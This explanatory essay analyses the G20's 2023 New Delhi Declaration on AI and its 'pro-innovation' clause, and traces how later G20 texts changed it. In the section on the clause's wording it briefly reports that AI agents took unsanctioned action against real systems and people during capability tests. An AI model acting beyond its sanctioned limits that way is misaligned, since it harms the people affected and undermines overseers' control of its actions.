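# The G20's 2023 New Delhi Declaration and its "pro-innovation" approach to AI regulation

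## What the G20 leaders agreed about AI in New Delhi

The New Delhi Declaration is a political statement that the leaders of the G20, a group of the world's large economies, adopted at their summit in India on 9 September 2023. One of its 83 paragraphs deals with artificial intelligence, and one line of that paragraph commits the members to "a pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach". Some have read this line as a call for global governance of AI, as in Deccan Herald's *G20 leaders call for global governance for AI*, and others have read it as opposition to strict regulation.

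### What a G20 declaration is

The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, which joined at the New Delhi summit. Its leaders meet once a year under a rotating presidency, which India held in 2023, followed by Brazil and South Africa. In a review of its own workings, the G20 (2025) defined its informality as the "absence of a charter, treaty, or permanent secretariat". It also has no legislature to make rules or court to enforce them.

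The sherpas, officials who act as the leaders' personal representatives, negotiate the text of a declaration. The Global Summitry Project's *About the G20* describes this as a primary part of their work. They decide by consensus, which *What the G20 Summit Declaration Means* (Gu, 2025) explains as the absence of any objection from a member in attendance. Governments can therefore accept text they don't strongly support. Because any of them can also block a sentence, the final text tends to consist of sentences that each government can interpret in its own favour.

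In *Outcome of the 2023 G20 Summit in New Delhi, India*, Jütten (2023) told the European Parliament that all members supported the declaration, so its AI paragraph had the assent of China, the United States and the EU. The G20 kept adopting declarations by consensus until November 2025, when South Africa adopted one by what it called "sufficient consensus", without the United States and Argentina. A White House official, in The Wire's *With US Absent, G20 Adopts Declaration That Skirts Global Wars*, protested that consensus-only documents were a long-standing G20 tradition.

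The declaration does not legally bind G20 members. States do not ratify it, and no court hears complaints that a member has ignored it. Kirton and Warren (2024), in *The Rio Summit's Solid Decision-Making Performance*, call the promises in these texts "politically binding" and counted 242 of them at New Delhi. The AI paragraph sets no deadline and contains no convention for states to sign. Directly after it, in the passage on international taxation, the leaders say they want a Multilateral Convention ready for signature, which would create legal duties for the states that sign and ratify it.

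That leaves reputation and some outside monitoring to hold members to their promises. The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto picks a few promises from each summit and checks whether members kept them. For AI, *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) covers the promise to promote international cooperation and discussions on governance. It tracked members from September 2023 to October 2024 and gave all 20 on its list full marks. These scores mostly show how little the promise demanded. The guidelines counted verbal affirmation as a form of cooperation, and the first item in Argentina's file is a seminar on web accessibility and AI. The group did not score the pro-innovation clause separately.

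### The AI paragraph, line by line

The declaration's AI text is paragraph 61, under the heading "Harnessing Artificial Intelligence (AI) Responsibly for Good and for All". It closes a chapter on technology, after passages on digital public infrastructure, crypto-assets and central bank digital currencies. It is on page 24 of the official PDF from India's foreign ministry, whose pages are still marked "Zero Draft", apparently by oversight. The Dutch government's copy of the G20 (2023) declaration has the same label and wording.

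The leaders begin by saying that AI's rapid progress "promises prosperity and expansion of the global digital economy". They then say they aim to use AI for the public good "in a responsible, inclusive and human-centric manner" while protecting people's rights and safety.

The declaration then lists eleven matters that "must be addressed" if the development, deployment and use of AI are to be responsible: human rights, transparency and explainability (whether people can find out how a system reached its result), fairness, accountability, regulation, safety, human oversight, ethics, biases, privacy, and data protection. "Must" is the strongest verb in that paragraph of the declaration, but the leaders did not specify who must address these matters, how, or by when. They also did not indicate whether they wanted more regulation or less.

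The next sentence sets three aims: to unlock AI's potential, share its benefits equitably and mitigate its risks. To achieve these aims, the leaders will promote international cooperation and "further discussions on international governance for AI". "Further" could be an adjective or a verb, and Raina and Batra read it as a verb meaning "advance". Either way, the leaders promised only discussions. They did not agree that international governance of AI should exist, or decide what form it might take or which organisation should host the talks. Much of the case that the G20 called for global regulation has to rest on this promise of discussions.

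Three commitments end the paragraph:

- The leaders reaffirm the G20 AI Principles of 2019, and will "endeavour to share information" on ways of using AI to support solutions in the digital economy.
- They "will pursue" the pro-innovation approach, which they describe as one that "maximizes the benefits" of AI and "takes into account the risks". They give no further definition.
- They will promote responsible AI for achieving the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 aims on poverty, health, education, climate and other matters that UN members set themselves for 2030.

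None of this names an action that an outsider could confirm was done. The leaders are firmer about crypto-assets in paragraph 58, on the previous page, where they ask for common international rules, which they do not do for AI. They endorse recommendations for regulation, supervision and oversight from the Financial Stability Board, the body that coordinates financial regulators across countries. They ask the Board and other standard-setters to promote consistent implementation around the world "to avoid regulatory arbitrage", which means firms moving to wherever the rules are weakest. They also have their finance ministers take up a roadmap the next month.

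### The principles of 2019

The most specific standards for AI in paragraph 61 are the G20 AI Principles, which it refers to. G20 trade and digital economy ministers adopted the principles in Tsukuba, Japan, in June 2019. Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers endorse AI principles* records that the ministers drew them from a recommendation that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies, had adopted the month before. The OECD text thereby gained the support of governments outside the OECD, including China, India and Russia.

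The annex to the G20 (2019) ministerial statement contains five principles:

- Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. AI should bring good outcomes for people and the planet, for instance by reducing inequalities or protecting nature.
- Human-centred values and fairness. Those who build and run AI should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including privacy, non-discrimination and labour rights, and should provide safeguards such as a "capacity for human determination".
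- Transparency and explainability. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and anyone whom its decision harms should get enough plain information to challenge it.
- Robustness, security and safety. Systems should work properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. Their makers should keep data and decisions traceable and manage risks at each phase of a system's life.
- Accountability. Those who build and run AI should answer for its proper functioning and for respect of the other principles.

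Most of these duties fall on "AI actors", roughly the organisations and people that develop or operate the systems, and several include qualifiers such as "appropriate to the context". The ministers wrote in their statement that the principles "are non-binding", and reaffirming them in 2023 did not change that.

The second half of the annex makes recommendations to governments. The G20 "supports" the principles but only "takes note of" these recommendations, which in diplomatic usage means it has not agreed to follow them. One recommendation, fairly close to the 2023 clause, is that governments review and adapt their regulatory frameworks to encourage innovation and competition in trustworthy AI.

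Another passage in the Tsukuba statement, on digital technology in general, is an even closer forerunner. In it, the ministers promised to strive for "innovation-friendly policies" and to look for barriers to innovation that they could remove. They mentioned regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out new products under a regulator's supervision, and added that governance should itself be innovative "while not losing legal certainty". G20 ministers had therefore already expressed the idea four years before the leaders used a new phrase for it in New Delhi.

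### How the paragraph came about

According to Raina and Batra, G20 leaders committed at the 2020 Riyadh summit to more discussion of AI among governments, business and civil society. In Rome in 2021, they agreed to advance the principles with the needs of small firms and start-ups in mind. But the most obvious place to look for the source of the 2023 wording is the meeting of digital economy ministers in Bengaluru on 19 August 2023, three weeks before the New Delhi summit.

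The G20 ministers' *Outcome Document and Chair's Statement* (2023) mentions AI only briefly and never uses the phrase "pro-innovation". The ministers had three priorities: digital public infrastructure (shared systems for such things as identity and payments), security and trust in the digital economy, and digital skills. They welcomed Brazil's plan to work on AI, along with other topics, during the next presidency. An annex on skills mentions that automation and AI may eliminate some jobs and change others, and a footnote cites UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. By contrast, the ministers welcomed a framework for digital public infrastructure in Bengaluru, and the leaders welcomed the same framework in New Delhi.

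There is no known published account of who proposed the AI paragraph or who wanted the words "pro-innovation" in it. The best-known inside account, by India's sherpa, Amitabh Kant, is about the dispute over the war in Ukraine. Kant (2025), in *G20 India leaders' declaration nearly failed. A non-negotiable plan saved it*, describes more than 16 drafts and a final text that he presented to the other sherpas as non-negotiable at midnight on the eve of the summit. He writes that the sherpas had already reached consensus on all other paragraphs, including the contentious ones about climate and energy.

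The 200 hours of negotiation and 300 bilateral meetings that Jütten reports are therefore poor evidence of a struggle over AI. The members may have found the AI paragraph easy because they agreed, or because its wording was loose enough to fit different policies. Without a drafting record, nobody outside the negotiations can tell which, and statements about what India, the United States or the EU meant by the clause are guesses.

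### What leaders said the next day

On 10 September, the day after adopting the declaration, several leaders at the summit went further than their joint text. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, recalled the 2019 principles and called for going "one step further" with a framework for responsible, human-centric AI governance (PMIndia, *PM's Statement at G20 Summit Session 3*). He did not say what the framework would contain, only that India would make suggestions and that all countries should share in the benefits. He was more direct about crypto-currencies in the same speech, calling for global standards to regulate them and offering the Basel standards for banks as the model.

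In *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20*, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen (2023) said that even the makers of AI were asking politicians to regulate it. She pointed to the EU's own AI law, then still a proposal, and said that Europe and its partners should develop a global framework for AI risks. She also wanted a body similar to the IPCC, the UN's climate panel.

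Bloomberg's *G-20 Broadens Debate on AI Risks and Mulls Global Oversight* (2023) misleadingly described this as an "oversight body". The IPCC assesses research and has no authority over any government. Von der Leyen wanted scientists, entrepreneurs and innovators to supply knowledge about AI's risks and possible benefits, and she did not mention oversight in connection with the new body.

Other leaders were less specific. Germany's finance minister, Christian Lindner, told reporters that experts were just beginning to work on common rules for the ethics of AI. Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, echoed Modi's call, and President Biden argued for a commitment to developing and using AI responsibly, according to *The G20 Summit*, a commentary from the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank.

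The declaration includes neither Modi's framework nor von der Leyen's panel. The leaders had settled its text the day before, and the closest it comes to either proposal is the line about discussions on international governance. GMF concluded that consensus on AI had "proved elusive" and that the leaders had made no commitments beyond the 2019 principles and more talks. That is a little too severe, because the leaders also promised to pursue a pro-innovation approach, a phrase that does not appear in the 2019 principles.

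## What "pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach" means

The New Delhi Declaration does not define "pro-innovation", so readers have to infer its meaning from the surrounding text, earlier uses of the phrase, and the policies of the governments that agreed to it.

### The wording

"Will pursue" is a promise of effort, with no deadline, measure of success or duty to report. Elsewhere in the declaration, the G20 leaders make more exact commitments that an outsider can check. They commit to halving the digital gender gap by 2030, and they ask the OECD and the International Labour Organization to report every year on the gap between men and women in the labour force.

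The G20 leaders also promised "a" pro-innovation approach, without saying whether all members would share it. In the declaration's next paragraph, on taxation, they welcomed rules for a global minimum tax "as a common approach". They didn't use the word "common" for AI, so the natural reading is that each member follows its own approach.

The slash in "regulatory/governance" makes the promise even looser. Regulation usually means binding rules that a public authority enforces. Governance also includes technical standards, official guidance, voluntary codes and a company's internal checks. The clause does not require members to have both, so a government can comply through law or through softer measures.

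Governments use both binding law and softer measures, but mostly the softer ones. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers rules for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. Its sample includes the EU but not the United States or China, and eleven of the twenty jurisdictions are in the G20. Only 22 percent of the provisions it covers were in binding law. The rest were in sources such as guidance, national strategies and draft bills.

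The clause sets a stronger requirement for benefits than for risks. The approach should "maximize" the benefits but only "take into account" the risks, which a government could do by studying a risk and deciding not to act on it. In 2019, G20 ministers treated the two more evenly, offering guidance for "maximizing and sharing the benefits from AI, while minimizing the risks and concerns". However, the surest way to minimize the risks of AI is to have no AI, which would also remove the benefits.

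It is also unclear what a government should do when benefits and risks conflict. Suppose a diagnostic tool would do 10 units of good and 30 units of harm. A government that maximized benefits alone would allow it, while one that maximized benefits minus harms would keep it off the market. The second reading fits the rest of the declaration's paragraph better, because the leaders introduce their three commitments with "To this end" right after a sentence that gives mitigating risks as one of their aims.

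The clause ends with "the use of AI", which leaves unclear whether it covers building AI systems. Earlier in the paragraph, the leaders used the fuller phrase "development, deployment and use". On a narrow reading, a pro-innovation approach only has to consider what happens once people use a finished system.

The gap could matter because some risks appear while developers and evaluators are still testing a model. According to Schwab and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute and two leading developers each published accounts in July 2026 of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute alone recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. A test could count as a "use", but the leaders did not settle whether it does.

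A government that wants to regulate developers can still rely on the earlier list, which the clause does not cancel. The list covers development and includes regulation, safety and human oversight among the matters that "must be addressed".

### Earlier uses of the phrase

"Pro-innovation" was already a label in British politics by 2023. According to Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman's *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), Theresa May's government described its approach to regulation as "agile", and Boris Johnson's government rebranded it as "pro-innovation" while looking for economic benefits from Brexit. In July 2021 the technology secretary, Oliver Dowden, used the phrase for a digital regulation plan, which he presented as an opportunity created by leaving the EU. A year later, ministers applied it to AI in a policy paper, where they asked regulators to focus on high risks rather than hypothetical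 ones and to prefer guidance and voluntary measures to new burdens.

The fullest version came in the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper (a formal statement of proposed policy) published in March 2023, over five months before the New Delhi summit. It defines "pro-innovation" as "enabling rather than stifling responsible innovation". The government also wanted its system to be proportionate, trustworthy, adaptable, clear and collaborative.

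The government set out five principles for all sectors: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and contestability (people's ability to challenge a harmful decision and seek redress). Existing regulators would work out what these meant in their own fields. A team inside government would monitor the results and look for gaps, but the government would not create a new AI regulator or, at first, introduce a new law. Ministers expected to place regulators under a legal duty to have "due regard" to the principles later, unless monitoring showed that the system worked without one.

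The white paper says that regulation can increase innovation, and gives the example of product safety law, which had led firms to invent safer products. It also reports complaints from industry that the lack of rules spanning different sectors created uncertainty. Its hypothetical example is an insurance company that uses AI to set its prices. The company might have to follow data protection, equality, consumer and financial services law together, with little help in finding out which rules applied.

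Critics focused more on the lack of new legislation. Sanchez-Graells (2023), in *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do*, called the policy "light-touch" and said it was going against the trend, at a time when even some AI developers wanted robust regulation. The criticism is fair because the government put off making new rules, even though it believed good ones could help innovation.

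The UK government's later response to the consultation on its white paper kept "pro-innovation" in the title and devoted a section to the case for new responsibilities for developers of highly capable general-purpose AI. So even as the UK government used the phrase, a pro-innovation approach could, at least in principle, include duties on model developers.

The G20 clause and the UK white paper both use the word "pro-innovation" and focus on the use of AI, but this does not show that the UK supplied the wording. The G20 had older material of its own to draw on, including its ministers' 2019 promise of "innovation-friendly policies" and the OECD recommendation from which they took the G20 AI Principles.

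The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) advises governments on creating "an enabling policy environment for AI". They should review their rules with innovation in mind, make it easier for trustworthy systems to move from research into use, and consider controlled settings in which firms can test them. In 2024 the OECD added that governments should cooperate across borders and adopt "outcome-based approaches", which set the result a firm must achieve but let the firm choose the method. OECD recommendations are not legally binding, though the organisation expects governments that adhere to them to do their best to implement them.

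G20 ministers only took note of this advice in 2019, but they went further in 2020, under Saudi Arabia's presidency. In a statement printed in Eye of Riyadh's *G20 digital economy ministers agree to realize digital technologies*, they supported both the principles and the recommendations to governments. They also committed to advancing them "in accordance with national priorities", which left members free to adopt different laws.

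### How it differs from other kinds of regulation

People often use "pro-innovation" as a synonym for "light-touch", as Sanchez-Graells nearly does. It helps to distinguish "pro-innovation" from four other terms used in the same debates.

| Term | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-innovation | Regulation that aims to enable responsible innovation, however much or little law that takes | The UK's plan for a sandbox in which regulators help firms bring new AI products to market |
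| Light-touch | A policy of few new binding rules, relying on existing law, guidance and voluntary commitments | The UK's 2022 request that regulators prefer guidance and voluntary measures |
| Risk-based | Rules whose strictness rises with the harm that a use of AI could do | The EU's AI Act, which bans some practices, puts heavy duties on high-risk systems and leaves most others largely alone |
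| Sector-specific | Leaving AI to the regulators of each field, instead of one law for all AI | Guidance from the UK's medicines regulator on AI in medical devices |
| Precautionary | Restricting a technology before anyone has proved that it does harm, because the possible harm is serious | The call in an open letter of March 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems |

"Pro-innovation" describes an aim, while the other four terms describe ways of regulating, so one policy can fit several of them. The UK's 2023 plan was pro-innovation, light-touch and sector-specific. The EU's law is risk-based and covers all sectors, and the EU presents it as good for innovation too. Sector-specific regulation can also be strict. For example, a medicines regulator can demand years of evidence before a product reaches patients.

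A precautionary approach fits the clause least well. If a government must maximize benefits, the burden of explaining why seems to fall on anyone who wants to restrict AI. But the leaders did not limit the clause to proven risks, so a government could still act early against a serious danger and say it had taken the risk into account.

### Four governments that agreed to it

If the clause committed the governments that accepted it to a particular kind of regulation, their policies should have something in common. The EU, the UK, China and India are a good test because they regulate AI so differently.

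#### The European Union

The EU was still negotiating its AI Act when it agreed to the declaration. European Sources Online records that the European Parliament settled its negotiating position on 14 June 2023 and reached a deal with the member states on 9 December, three months after the leaders adopted the declaration. The EU later passed the act, which is binding and allows fines of up to 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches.

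The EU also described its AI Act as helpful to innovation. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal had a part on "measures in support of innovation", and Recital 25 of the final Act begins with the statement that it "should support innovation". The same recital gives this some practical effect by exempting AI systems built and used solely for scientific research.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, acknowledging that late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made compliance a heavier burden than expected. It narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so that fewer systems would count as high-risk, and extended relief for small firms to somewhat larger ones. Companies now have to support their staff's understanding of AI, where previously they had to ensure it.

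The same amendment made the Act stricter elsewhere by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. A system not built for this purpose can still fall under the ban if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

The EU's new AI bans took effect on 2 December 2026, but most duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 or 2028, depending on the type of system, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The EU could cite the pro-innovation clause to justify the delay, and it could equally say that the bans take account of risks.

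#### The United Kingdom

The UK's wording is the closest match to the clause, and of the two options in "regulatory/governance" it has chosen governance. In 2023 it set up an institute to test advanced models but did not regulate their development. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised to do so, but Ritchie and colleagues found that it had not by mid-2025. The UK still has no general AI law in late 2026. AI companies there remain subject to existing laws, such as those on data protection, discrimination and product safety.

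Ritchie and colleagues want a flexible regulator for the development of the most advanced AI and fewer barriers to innovation and adoption. If the UK followed their advice, it would have a stricter policy than it does now and could still call it pro-innovation.

#### China

China's binding Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023, less than four weeks before the summit. Companies that offer such services to the public must respect "core socialist values" in the content they generate, and those whose services could shape public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

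Chinese regulators nonetheless wrote support for innovation into the measures. They gave equal weight to development and security as a guiding principle, encouraged innovative uses of generative AI, and exempted research that does not lead to a service for the public in China. The government has since added further binding rules. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content, and since January 2026, the Cybersecurity Law has included an article that combines support for AI research with stronger risk monitoring.

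China's policy is therefore far from light-touch, and its controls on speech would be unacceptable to many other G20 members. However, the clause contains nothing about political control of content that could be held against China's policy. The 2019 principles include "democratic values", but like the clause, they are not binding.

#### India

India hosted the summit, and its later policy comes closest to the ordinary sense of "pro-innovation". In November 2025, its IT ministry published AI Governance Guidelines, which are voluntary. One of their seven principles, "Innovation over Restraint", holds that responsible innovation should take priority over caution, all else being equal. The ministry concluded that India did not need a separate AI law for now because existing laws could address many of the risks.

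India briefly took a stricter approach between the summit and those guidelines. In March 2024 the same ministry advised large platforms to get government permission before offering unreliable or under-tested AI models to Indian users. It dropped the permission requirement two weeks later, after start-ups and investors objected. In February 2026 it made labels compulsory for realistic AI-generated audio and video. India's approach is now mostly voluntary, with binding rules for particular harms.

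### What the clause would rule out

These four governments' policies share little beyond a stated wish to encourage innovation and some attention to risk. Each government can use the clause's wording to describe the policy it already has, so the clause is a poor guide to what any G20 member will do.

A few policies would be hard to reconcile with a pro-innovation approach that takes risks into account. A permanent ban on all AI would give up the benefits entirely. A law whose declared purpose was to hold back AI for its own sake would also conflict with the approach, as would a government's refusal to consider any risk from AI. No G20 government held any of these positions in 2023, so none had to give one up to agree.

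Most of the policies that people argue about fall in between. A government could require licences for powerful models, make developers pay for independent tests, or ban particular uses, and defend each measure as a way to build the public trust that new products need. The UK government made this argument about trust in its white paper. Another government could equally rely on the clause to reject all three measures as too burdensome for innovation.

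A long moratorium on developing the most advanced systems is the hardest case because it would deliberately stop innovation in one area, which conflicts with the plain meaning of "pro-innovation". Its supporters could reply that the clause refers to the use of AI, that people could still use existing systems, and that avoiding a disaster would preserve more benefits in the long run. That reading is strained, but the wording does not rule it out.

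The clause still favors innovation. The leaders chose "pro-innovation" over adjectives such as "safe" or "precautionary", and they used a stronger verb for benefits than for risks. An official who opposes a new rule can fairly cite that emphasis, but it is a preference about the aims of regulation, and each government decides how strict its rules should be.

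## How later G20 texts changed the phrase

G20 leaders repeated the phrase "pro-innovation" in 2024 but left it out in 2025. In September 2026, G20 ministers brought it back as a heading and agreed on principles that give it more content than it had in the New Delhi Declaration. The wording on risk and international cooperation also changed.

| Text | "Pro-innovation" | Risks | International talks | G20 AI Principles |
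|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi, 2023 (leaders) | "will pursue" | "takes into account the risks" | Discussions on international governance for AI | Reaffirm |
| Rio de Janeiro, 2024 (leaders) | "will seek to promote" | "will limit risks" | The same, with a role for the UN | Reaffirm |
| Johannesburg, 2025 (leaders) | Absent | "mitigate risks" | "Further discussions", with no mention of governance | Reaffirm |
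| Chapel Hill, 2026 (ministers) | In a heading only | "protecting our peoples from risks" | "Allowing for engagement in international discussions" | Acknowledge |

### Rio de Janeiro, November 2024

The Rio declaration repeats much of the New Delhi paragraph, including its opening sentence and its list of matters that "must be addressed", and adds data governance to that list. It also moves AI from the chapter on technology to one on reforming global governance institutions, after passages on the UN, international finance and trade.

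The later wording changed "will pursue" in the pro-innovation clause to "will seek to promote". This is weaker, because a government can promote an approach without adopting it, and can seek to promote it without success. But the approach itself is more cautious. It "will limit risks while enabling us to benefit from what it has to offer", which puts risks first and drops the requirement to maximize benefits. The 2023 wording allowed governments to study a risk and then leave it alone, which would not count as limiting it.

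The Rio declaration also refers to an approach "to AI", whereas the New Delhi declaration mentioned only risks from "the use of AI". This change mostly settles whether the clause covers the development of AI systems.

The rest of the paragraph leans further towards international cooperation than its predecessor. The leaders again promised to discuss international governance, and added that the discussions should include the voices of developing countries. They recognized the UN's role in AI cooperation "alongside other existing fora", called for helping developing countries build their own capacity, and reaffirmed UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI and the G20 AI Principles. They still didn't ask for a treaty, common rules or a new organisation.

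### Johannesburg, November 2025

In Rio, the leaders had said they looked forward to discussions in a task force or similar initiative on AI under South Africa's presidency. The task force met in Cape Town in September 2025 and noted the importance of "optimising the benefits of AI, whilst mitigating risks", according to the G20's *Chair's Statement* (2025). The leaders' summit followed in Johannesburg in November.

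The G20 (2025) declaration from Johannesburg does not contain "pro-innovation" or "international governance for AI". The leaders promised only "further discussions" to realize AI's potential, spread its benefits fairly and reduce its risks. The New Delhi and Rio declarations had named international governance as the subject of those discussions, but the Johannesburg declaration names no subject.

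Much of the other content from Rio stayed the same, including the list of matters that must be addressed, which still includes regulation. The leaders repeated the sentence about the UN's role but dropped the mention of UNESCO's recommendation. Most of the new material is about Africa, including a voluntary AI for Africa Initiative and better access to computing power, training and data.

The leaders omitted the pro-innovation clause but did not withdraw it. They "recall" the New Delhi and Rio declarations on "our commitments to harness the potential of digital and emerging technologies including AI", a description broad enough to include the clause without renewing it. No public explanation for the omission is known. The omission would be hard to present as a victory for supporters of strict regulation, because the declaration also dropped the phrase they would most want to quote. Elsewhere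 in the declaration, the leaders encouraged members to implement a "global regulatory framework" for crypto-assets.

The Johannesburg text is also weaker evidence of what the whole G20 wants, because the leaders adopted it without the United States and Argentina. The Free Press Journal's *G20 Summit 2025* (2025) reported that they did so despite American attempts to stop them.

### Chapel Hill, September 2026

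The United States took over the presidency in December 2025 and promised to return the G20 to a "core mission" of growth and prosperity, according to the Lowy Institute's *The G20 under Trump*. On 1 and 2 September 2026 it hosted a meeting of innovation ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. The ministers agreed on a G20 (2026) ministerial statement with six "pillars" and a separate four-page document, the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026).

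The first pillar is titled "Pro-Innovation Policy Frameworks". The phrase appears nowhere else in the two texts, although the ministers write several times that policy should "intentionally promote innovation". "Policy frameworks" is broader than the "regulatory/governance approach" of 2023 because it also covers research funding, public procurement and training.

The Carolina Principles are also broader, covering emerging technologies in general. They never mention AI, though the ministers plainly had it in mind. The other pillars of their statement deal with AI in public services, the skills workers will need, intellectual property and technical standards.

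The ministers dropped the list of matters that must be addressed, which the leaders had kept through three summits. That removed the references to human rights and human oversight, although the ministers do express respect for "fundamental freedoms". The ministers also "acknowledge" the G20 AI Principles, whereas the leaders had reaffirmed them each time. Acknowledging an earlier text means noting that it exists, without renewing the commitment. A companion G20 text on AI skills uses the same verb.

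The change is greatest on international cooperation. In 2023 the leaders said they would promote discussions on international governance for AI. In Chapel Hill the ministers asked each member to set its own policies and "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies". They allowed for international discussions but did not promise any. Of the four texts, the Chapel Hill text gives the least support to the idea that the G20 wants global AI regulation.

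### What the Carolina Principles recommend

The 24 principles fall into three groups, which follow a technology from research through testing to everyday use. Each group opens with "We aim to", so the principles do not impose obligations. Four of them matter most for regulation.

The ministers want governments to offer regulatory sandboxes and "experimental exemptions from select regulatory provisions" in supervised settings. A city might, for example, let a company test delivery robots on a few streets without the usual permit, while an inspector watches and can stop the trial. The ministers want risk management to continue during such trials. They also want governments to use the results when they revise or write rules, which could lead to stricter rules.

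Regulators should first apply the existing rules of their own fields to new technologies, because they already have the expertise and enforcement powers. A medicines regulator would deal with AI that reads X-rays, and a financial regulator with AI that scores loan applications. This approach is close to the British plan of 2023.

The ministers said any new regulation should focus on "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address". If a country already bans discrimination in lending, a second ban for lending by AI would duplicate it. A rule about AI agents that break into other computer systems during tests might fill a gap. How much new regulation this principle allows depends on when existing law counts as adequate, which the ministers left each government to decide.

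When governments evaluate a rule, they should consider what people lose if a useful technology arrives late or never. Suppose a diagnostic tool would save 100 lives a year and a safety review would delay it by two years. The delay would lead to 200 deaths the tool could have prevented, which a regulator could easily overlook if it counted only the harm done by products on the market. But if the review has a one-in-four chance of catching a flaw that would kill 1,000 people, it prevents 250 deaths on average and is worth the wait. The ministers asked for losses from delay to be weighed "among other factors", so they did not give speed priority over safety.

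These recommendations come with many qualifications. "Where appropriate" occurs four times in the principles, including those on exemptions and sector rules. The ministers say members should apply the principles flexibly, in view of their own laws and circumstances, and repeatedly call for secure and trustworthy technology. They also support "sector-specific, risk-based approaches" in their statement. The EU, whose AI Act is risk-based, could defend the Act as a response to gaps in older laws, although a single law for all sectors fits poorly with the preference for existing sector rules. Under another principle, governments should update requirements that are "no longer appropriately calibrated", which could mean too strict or too lax.

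Even so, the principles lean towards fewer new rules, whereas the 2023 clause stated no preference between existing and new law. An opponent of an AI bill can now ask its sponsors which gap it fills and what would be lost through the delay, and can point out that their government agreed to consider both questions.

### The headlines and the text

The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), a Bloomberg report, presented the outcome as a win for the Trump administration and Silicon Valley. Its account of sector-specific rules and the cost of delay is accurate, and "light-touch" is a fair description of the document's general direction. But it wrongly reported that the principles call on members to "avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI governance". Neither the principles nor the ministers' statement calls for governments to avoid or create such bodies.

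That demand matches what the United States wanted before the meeting. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, cited a Reuters report in which a White House official set out this position. Stan added that Canada had signalled it would argue for balancing innovation and public safety. As the meeting opened, American officials also urged members to avoid new rules for AI (Geo News, *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting*, 2026) and warned against an "FDA for AI" (IANS, *US rejects 'FDA for AI' at G20*, 2026). Such a regulator would have to approve AI products before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines.

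The ministers adopted none of these demands outright. They accepted new rules where there are gaps, and did not reject requiring approval before release. They also asked governments to streamline "permitting and approval processes" for pilot projects, which implies that some approvals will exist. It is unclear whether other members refused the stronger wording or the United States never formally proposed it.

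Jiji Press' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* reported that the ministers had called on countries to avoid regulations that would hinder companies' innovation. The closest sentence in their statement is milder: "Outdated or inflexible regulatory approaches can unintentionally restrict innovation." It warns about bad regulation, and the ministers then praise frameworks that are "well-designed, proportionate, and adaptable".

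MeriTalk, an American news site about government technology, came closest with "flexible, risk-based regulation". But it slightly overstated the position by adding that members favored existing rules "rather than creating new requirements", because the principles also allow new ones.

The claim that everyone agreed also overlooks South Africa, which the United States had excluded from the year's meetings, as the Lowy Institute explains. IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) quotes US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying "we had all 20 countries agree", but the G20 has 21 members. His number is correct if it covers every member except South Africa and counts the EU and the African Union as countries. The ministers described themselves more carefully, as "Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill".

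Members could also agree on the text while differing on policy. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice president for technology, told Bloomberg after the meeting that the EU was eager to boost innovation, but that governments needed to work together on threats such as attacks by rogue AI models.

### Miami and the Manchester Compact

So far only ministers have agreed to the Carolina Principles. The leaders are due to meet near Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, according to Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), and Bloomberg reported in September that the principles would go to them there for formal adoption. Adoption would give the principles more political weight but would not make them binding. The leaders could instead welcome or note the principles, which would be a weaker commitment.

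Consensus in Miami is not certain. The Lowy Institute describes a mixed year in which energy ministers agreed on four texts, but China objected to several paragraphs of the finance ministers' statement and trade ministers failed to agree on forced labour. The Carolina Principles should be one of the easier items to agree on, since China and the other governments represented in Chapel Hill have already accepted them.

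Britain, which takes over the presidency in 2027, wants a different kind of agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he would use the presidency to broker a global deal on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he named it the "Manchester Compact" and set out its central principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems.

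The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for the compact. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and be kept from bad actors. The UK's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the Miami summit.

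Burnham argues that an international deal is urgent because AI may soon improve itself without human direction. His government's announcement does not use the phrase "pro-innovation", although earlier British governments had used it to name their AI policy. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that the government would seek agreement on safeguards through the G20 before introducing dedicated AI legislation, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight.

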